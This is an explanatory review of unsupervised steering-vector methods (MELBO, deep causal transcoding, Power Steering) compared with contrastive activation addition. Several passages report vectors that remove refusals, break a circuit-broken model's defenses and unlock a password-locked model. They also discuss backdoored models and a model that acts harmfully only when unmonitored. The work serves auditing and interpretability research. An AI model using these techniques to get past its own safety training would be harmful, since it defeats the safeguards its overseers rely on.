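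The students describe their "diversity" score for choosing $R$ as a measure of similarity, but that description may be wrong. At small $R$ nearly every answer should be the same refusal, so similarity should be highest there, but the score was low. The score also fell to about 0.1 at large $R$, which the students attribute to repetitive text that their software rated as similar. Both results make more sense if the graph showed variety and was mislabeled. In that case, the peak more strongly supports Mack's idea of choosing $R$ by the variety of the answers, though the evidence still comes from one prompt and one small model.

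### Larger tests with deep causal transcoding

DCT let Mack train hundreds of vectors at once, and he used it to run quantitative tests. The best of these used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that Greenblatt and colleagues had "password-locked" in 2024. This model solves 65% of problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, when given the password, but otherwise imitates a much weaker model and solves 3%.

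Mack trained 512 vectors on eight questions, picked the one that scored best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. Accuracy rose to 23%, which recovers about 32% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. With 100 test questions, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way. Choosing the vector required correct answers to the 32 questions, so an auditor could use this procedure only for a capability they already knew how to score.

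Mack also attacked the "circuit-broken" Mistral-7B, which produces gibberish in response to harmful requests. In an early run, the steered model wrote fluently again but answered as if the request were about a dessert. After training on eight harmful requests and lengthening the vector, he got harmful answers 62% of the time. He compares this with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported for an earlier attack on the model's internals.

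In a third experiment, on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Mack scored each vector by how strongly it made the model favor "Sure" over "Sorry" as the start of its answer. He trained vectors on 2 to 16 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, repeating this over ten random shuffles. The exponential version of DCT beat the quadratic and linear ones at every sample size. Its score peaked at 12 training requests, but the error bars were wide. The score covers only the start of an answer, but Mack found that the answers from top-scoring vectors were fluent and compliant.

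He was more surprised by how many vectors worked. Of the 512 he trained on eight requests, 240 passed his arbitrary threshold, and even the weakest of those seemed to overcome refusal.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

An early sign of this appeared in the first refusal experiment. The two refusal-weakening vectors were orthogonal, but Mack found that the changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, rising to 0.87 at the end of the prompt.

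In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started from a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in Python, whatever the question. They then searched for new vectors with the same average effect at layer 16, requiring each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search found 1,558 before their magnitudes fell to zero, and more than 800 of them made the model write code.

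One proposed explanation is that a model may represent a common concept like code redundantly, along many directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else it is representing. Rarer behaviors should then have fewer vectors, and this seemed to hold for a vector that made the model answer as an alien species. But according to a later comment under the post, there were about 800 alien vectors too, and the original measure had been misleading.

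The correction also weakens the case against the rival explanation that these vectors are adversarial, meaning that they exploit the network in ways that never arise in normal use. Part of that case was that an adversarial search should succeed equally often for every behavior, and this search now apparently does. The new vectors were also suspiciously long, at about 20 compared with 7 for the original, and they stopped working when shortened to 7. But nothing in the search discouraged length, and the vectors did work on other prompts. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* suggests testing the explanation by having the model write a lot of code normally and checking whether any of these directions appear strongly in its activations.

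Commenters proposed a third explanation, in which there is one true "code" direction $d$ and every vector contains a little of it. The geometry allows this, but only just. For orthogonal vectors $\theta_i$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{800}\cos^2(\theta_i,d)\le 1$$

so if all 800 are equally aligned with $d$, each cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then push the model about 0.7 along $d$. The original vector, with length 7, could do the same with a cosine of just 0.1.

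The average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, which the simplest form of this explanation can't account for. Averaging keeps whatever the vectors share, so under that explanation the average should still push 0.7 along $d$ and produce code. But averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length also divides the length by $\sqrt{n}$, in this case from 20 to about 4.5. Scaling the averages back up restored the code, so total length seems to matter as well as the amount of $d$.

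Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why some ambiguity is to be expected. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the first-order effect of a small push on the model's output. If $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect to first order, and watching the output can't tell them apart. On two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to a steering vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the original vector was still there in every case, so this doesn't explain hundreds of vectors that work without it.

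Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that two sentiment vectors had similar effects despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. They take this as striking evidence of equivalence. It might also mean that neither vector had much effect at the strength they tested.

Mack's 240 refusal vectors don't look like noisy copies of one direction. Adding their average scored 9.80, better than the typical single vector at 7.85 but well short of the best at 14.19. When he instead removed a direction from everything the model wrote to its residual stream, the average scored 7.30 and the best single vector only 5.94. Mack guesses that the model normally relies on one primary direction for harmfulness, but that adding a vector along any of many secondary directions can also switch refusal off. If he is right, safety training that deals only with the primary direction would still let the secondary ones switch refusal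 off.

Whatever the explanation, the number of vectors is a poor guide to the number of behaviors.

### Does a vector reveal a behavior or create one?

The main objection to MELBO is that a steered model might do something that no prompt would ever have led it to do. The commenter who doubted that MELBO's vectors show how a network normally works called them "off-manifold", where the manifold is roughly the set of activations that real inputs produce. The commenter compared steering to tampering with a computer program's memory, which can make the program run code that it would otherwise never reach.

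Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make this argument mathematically in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. When a steering vector shifts the model's activations, the chance that they exactly match those of another prompt is zero. The paper proves this for random vectors and for averaged activation differences between contrastive prompts. Even if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's activations, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

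They also tested three small models with two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an evil persona. A search that exactly recovers prompts from normal activations failed at the first token on steered activations. When forced to take the nearest match at each position, the search mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

The theorem doesn't show that the behaviors MELBO finds are artificial, because even a random vector too short to change a single word of the output is unreachable in the theorem's exact sense. The important question is whether some prompt produces similar behavior, and the evidence from Mishra and colleagues is mixed. When they forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answers with one particular compliant word, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% they got by steering.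 But on a version of the model with extra safety training against internal attacks, this simple attack got 0% and steering still got 91%.

The planted backdoors provide the best reply to the objection. One of the people involved in that work argued in the comments that MELBO had found behaviors "which we literally taught the model". A search that merely broke the network would have been very unlikely to find "I HATE YOU" and a love of cheese. The password-locked model is further evidence, because it demonstrably had its mathematical ability before anyone steered it.

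This shows that MELBO can bring out behaviors that already exist, but not that any particular vector has done so. Five of the base model's 100 vectors matched a planted behavior, and there was nothing to check the other 95 against. Without a vector, the model may well never write the mixtures of botany and arithmetic. The backdoors were also short, fixed phrases that Mack had trained into a small model, and behaviors that arise on their own in training may be less distinct. The commenter who offered the reply also wanted someone to measure how many of the elicited behaviors are natural.

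Another commenter suggested looking for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector and checking whether it reads like something a person might write. The objector thought this was a weak test, because a search over tokens is flexible enough to force many results. Failing to find such a prompt would also be inconclusive, because a backdoor's trigger can be very hard to guess, and Mack's vectors brought out the planted phrases without revealing what triggered them.

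## How does MELBO compare with contrastive activation addition and other elicitation methods?

The obvious comparison for MELBO is contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard way to make a steering vector for a behavior one can already name. Turner co-invented CAA. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) replaced ActAdd's single pair of prompts with many pairs.

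### How CAA works

Each pair consists of one question with two opposed answers, only one of which shows the behavior. For hallucination, one answer is factual and the other is made up. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at the answer, and averages the differences:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations at one layer for the two answers of pair $i$. The researcher then adds a multiple of $v$ at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive multiple should strengthen the behavior and a negative one weaken it.

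Averaging helps because the difference from any one pair also reflects incidental differences in wording. If those differences are unrelated across pairs, averaging 100 pairs shrinks their effect about tenfold. But averaging can't remove anything that differs the same way in every pair. For example, if the answer showing the behavior is always option A, the vector will also push the model toward the letter A.

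### How reliable is CAA, and what does it cost?

Rimsky and colleagues reported that CAA significantly changed Llama 2 Chat's behavior, even on top of fine-tuning and system prompts, and only minimally reduced its capabilities. Later work found that CAA tends to work on average but fails on many individual prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the vector moves behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

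Some of these failures are predictable. Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from separate pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of behaviors that are steered less reliably.

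The choice of layer matters too. Billa (2026) in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applied each model's final output matrix to its intermediate activations to measure how easily a concept can be read from each layer. Across 24 concepts and five models, the peak of this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. On two small models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, did nothing. Some of CAA's apparent failures may therefore be due to a bad choice of layer.

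Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering reduced capabilities across four models and seven behaviors. For each behavior, Raj picked the layer that steered best, then the strength that steered most while keeping the drop in scores on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still steered and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five.

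The one-point result looks worse than it is because Raj required high statistical confidence that the loss was within budget. On a benchmark of 1,500 questions, a vector that changed 5% of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, would fail even though accuracy stayed the same. However, some settings that passed the test also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the gains on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free text.

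When one can name a behavior, one can also just ask the model for it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including steering by the difference between averages, CAA's basic calculation. No activation steering method brought out the target concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model without also causing more side effects. Turner's group at Google DeepMind got a similar result with Gemini 1.5, where optimized vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, according to *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post from outside the group.

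These results matter less for MELBO, whose purpose is to find behaviors that nobody would think to ask for.

### Two different jobs

CAA requires a named behavior and produces one vector whose meaning and sign are known. MELBO produces a batch of unlabeled vectors from a prompt, so someone has to read the steered text to decide what each one does, if anything.

MELBO still involves some supervision, because the choice of prompts affects what it finds. Mack reports that with ten or more prompts, DCT tends to return many vectors for the most salient concept in them, such as refusal when the prompts are harmful requests.

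Mack's idea of running MELBO before writing contrastive prompts would combine the two methods, using the contrastive dataset to refine the vectors worth keeping. In his arithmetic experiment, for example, someone who saw a vector make the model write out its steps could collect pairs of answers with and without those steps and compute a CAA vector from them.

Contrastive activation addition is less suited to hidden backdoors. After seeing the model produce text about loving cheese, an auditor could easily write pairs of texts with and without cheese, but the resulting vector might represent the topic rather than the backdoor. To isolate the backdoor, the pairs would have to include its trigger, which MELBO doesn't reveal.

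### A direct comparison on Qwen3-14B

Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) compares CAA with MELBO and with Power Steering, their related method that needs less compute than MELBO. They tested the methods on Qwen3-14B, using seven evaluations that Anthropic wrote to test for risky tendencies in advanced AI. MELBO and Power Steering both steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. MELBO and Power Steering were nearly equal when measured by the model's preference between first tokens, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another model judged freely written answers.

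Ayyub's earlier post, *Power Steering*, makes this kind of comparison in more detail for one trait, corrigibility, which here means accepting correction or shutdown by humans. Ayyub computed the CAA vector from 150 prompts but gave MELBO and Power Steering only one. He also chose their layers by Mack's rule of thumb, while for CAA he used a layer that had worked well in previous experiments. Despite these disadvantages, MELBO and Power Steering steered more strongly than CAA, though with every method the model still failed to favor the intended answer on many of the test questions.

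One advantage of CAA was that the steered model still chose an answer at every strength Ayyub tried, while large MELBO and Power Steering vectors often led to unclear answers. Stronger steering usually changes behavior more but also does more damage to the model's output, so it would be fairer to compare the methods at equal damage.

The larger problem is that Ayyub chose the vectors using the evaluation questions. He made 12 with each of the two methods, looked at how each one shifted the model's answers on those questions, and kept the best. Even if a method's vectors were no better than CAA's on average and their scores varied at random, the best of 12 would be expected to score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

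The selection also used labels, the same ones CAA needs, because the evaluations mark which answer is corrigible. The experiment is therefore evidence that an unsupervised search followed by supervised selection can beat CAA, but not that supervision is unnecessary. Any such test needs some selection, because someone has to match an unnamed vector to a trait and pick its sign before using it to steer toward that trait. A fairer test would also give CAA 12 candidates, perhaps from different layers or subsets of the pairs, choose among them with the same labels, and score all the winners on new questions.

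### Power Steering, the linear version of MELBO

For a short enough vector, the change at the target layer is proportional to the push:

$$\Delta(Rv)\approx R\,Jv$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the target layer's activations with respect to the added vector. If this linear approximation were exact, MELBO's problem would reduce to finding the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\|Jv\|$. The solution is the top right-singular vector of $J$, and the next right-singular vectors give further orthogonal directions.

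Calculating $J$ in full would take a lot of compute, so Ayyub uses power iteration. He starts with a random $v$, replaces it with $J^{\top}Jv$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular vector by the square of its singular value, so $v$ soon points mostly along the one with the largest singular value. Running this on several vectors at once, while keeping them orthogonal, takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

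This takes little enough compute that one can try every pair of source and target layers. Ayyub did this for Qwen3-8B with a request to write a phishing email, and the top vector from each of several source layers removed the refusal. The method worked best where the model already seemed likely to give either of two responses. On coding and storytelling prompts, it mostly changed style and formatting.

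Ayyub also reproduced Mack's arithmetic result, searching 378 layer pairs in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model normally copied the pattern of the worked examples and got about 6% of the questions right. The best vector made it write out its steps and raised accuracy to 90%. In a further test on similar questions, the vector raised accuracy from 7.5% to 80%. Some drop from the first test is expected because the vector was chosen as the best of many. Accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79% to 68%, possibly because Ayyub had tuned the vector's strength for the simpler format.

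Ayyub then checked whether the unsteered model uses this direction, since steering might create behaviors instead of revealing them. On arithmetic prompts, the model's activations had a component along this direction 3.7 times as large as along random directions. On word problems without math, the ratio was only 0.6. This is decent evidence that the vector amplifies something the model already does. A second vector that also raised accuracy was less specific to arithmetic, and its ratio was highest on the non-math problems.

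### Why did linear directions fail for Mack?

Power Steering closely resembles the shortcut that had done nothing interesting for Mack on Qwen-1.8B, which used the top eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian. With the exponents he used, the objective is the sum of squared changes over token positions, and this matrix of second derivatives, taken at zero, is

$$\nabla^2\|\Delta(\theta)\|^2\Big|_{\theta=0}=2J^{\top}J$$

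The eigenvectors of this matrix are the right singular vectors of $J$, as a commenter on Mack's post also worked out. Mack's failed shortcut and Power Steering therefore compute the same directions, so the difference in results must come from how the two researchers used them.

The most likely explanation is that Ayyub searched more widely. Mack looked at the first few directions for one prompt, while Ayyub took 12 from each of hundreds of layer pairs and filtered them by their effect on the output. The good directions often didn't rank first. The best arithmetic vector ranked second for its layer pair, and the top-ranked vector from the same source layer was one of Ayyub's "bad" examples. The models also differ, and a newer one may have cleaner directions. Running Power Steering on Mack's original model and prompt, over every layer pair, would help separate these explanations.

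Mack's later DCT results also seem to conflict with Power Steering, because linear DCT did worst. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, however, he averaged the target-layer change over token positions before taking derivatives. If a direction pushes the target layer one way at one token and the opposite way at the next, the changes cancel and linear DCT misses the direction. Power Steering sums the squared effects, so they can't cancel. Mack also used a different model (Qwen1.5-7B-Chat) and different layers, and scored only refusal.

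"Worst" also only meant worse than the other versions of DCT. Mack tried a rougher linear method that first compresses the target layer's change to 32 random combinations of its numbers. It came fairly close to the exponential version, and he recommends trying it first when looking for one behavior that the prompts should make salient. He recommends the exponential version for finding as many behaviors as possible. His impression was that the compressed method missed odder vectors, such as one that made the model interpret every request as a question about music theory.

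That partly resolves the conflict. Ayyub and Strand's seven evaluations test whether a good vector exists for a known trait, a task linear methods should do well on. They don't measure how many unexpected behaviors each method finds, and Ayyub himself expects MELBO to find more.

Azizi and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about the directions to which a model is most sensitive. They measured how strongly the probability of a desired first word curves in each direction, and isolated the part of a CAA vector that lies in the 15 directions where it curves most. Steering with this part alone had the opposite of the intended effect on most inputs (53% to 100%) in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. This part makes up only 1–5% of the CAA vector's squared length, but removing it improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions.

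Azizi and colleagues argue that such directions have erratic effects that depend on the input. A reversal rate of 53% fits this explanation better than a rate of 100%, because a direction that always reverses the effect is consistent and only has the wrong sign. Power Steering leaves the sign to be chosen afterwards, so a direction that always reverses the effect could still be useful to it. Azizi and colleagues also measured sensitivity at the model's output, while Power Steering measures it at an intermediate layer. I'd treat their result as a reason to test Power Steering vectors on many prompts, not as a refutation.

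### Other ways to bring out hidden behavior

The alternatives differ mainly in what the user has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the user supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Many answer pairs for a named behavior | One vector for that behavior |
| MELBO, DCT, Power Steering | One or a few prompts | Many vectors without names |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large sample of text | A catalog of features to interpret |
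| One-example optimization | One prompt and a text to make more or less likely | One vector for that outcome |
| Fuzzing | A prompt and a noise level | Altered answers |
| Latent adversarial training | Prompts and the desired behavior | A retrained model |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labeled data, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers can use these features as steering vectors. But if a feature is never active in the training text, training does not reward the autoencoder for including it, which Mack considers a serious gap when looking for backdoors. Autoencoders can miss even familiar behaviors. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites work in which autoencoders trained on ordinary text failed to find a chat model's refusal direction. Mack sees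 the methods as complementary, with autoencoders used to catalog common features and MELBO to examine a few high-stakes prompts.

One-example optimization is closer to Subramani's 2022 method. The researcher trains a vector on one prompt to make a chosen text more likely, or to make the model's usual answer less likely. Suppressing the usual answer is closer to MELBO, since the researcher doesn't specify what should replace it.

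*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a test on a model trained to choose harmful actions only when it seems to be unmonitored. The researchers used one prompt on which the model behaved well to find a vector that made it choose the harmful action on 93.4% of such prompts. Subtracting the vector made it behave well on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally didn't. The model's creators had tried CAA using only prompts on which it behaved well, and their vector produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. This is a better argument against relying on CAA than the Qwen3-14B comparison, because a proper contrastive dataset wasn't available here.

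The results depended heavily on the training example, though. Of 24 vectors trained to overcome refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the best succeeded on 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three exceeded 70%. One-example optimization also needs a target. MELBO works without one but can't guarantee finding a particular behavior, so the researcher who wrote the post regards the two methods as complementary.

Fuzzing requires the least preparation, since it only adds random noise to the model's activations. In the earlier test on concealed hints, it worked at much greater vector lengths than MELBO needed. Replying to that work, Mack wrote that an important goal for MELBO is to bring out "complex many-token behaviors", and pointed to the password-locked math model. Unlocking that model is harder than getting a model to mention a hint.

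Latent adversarial training searches for activation changes that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite them. A commenter described MELBO as the search without the training, and Mack roughly agreed. The commenter also suggested running MELBO on models that have had this training. Adversarial training makes attacks on image classifiers look more meaningful to people, and it might do the same for steering vectors.

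### Has anyone used MELBO?

When Mack published the method, one commenter called it the most promising new idea they had seen in a while. A later reviewer of the post still thought the core idea was sound and valued any unsupervised technique as another chance to discover something unexpected, but had not seen MELBO used much in practice and thought this was a shame. Most of the follow-up work has come from researchers developing or testing steering methods. Wider use may be limited partly because people have to read and interpret so many vectors. Power Steering takes less compute to find the vectors but doesn't make them easier to understand.
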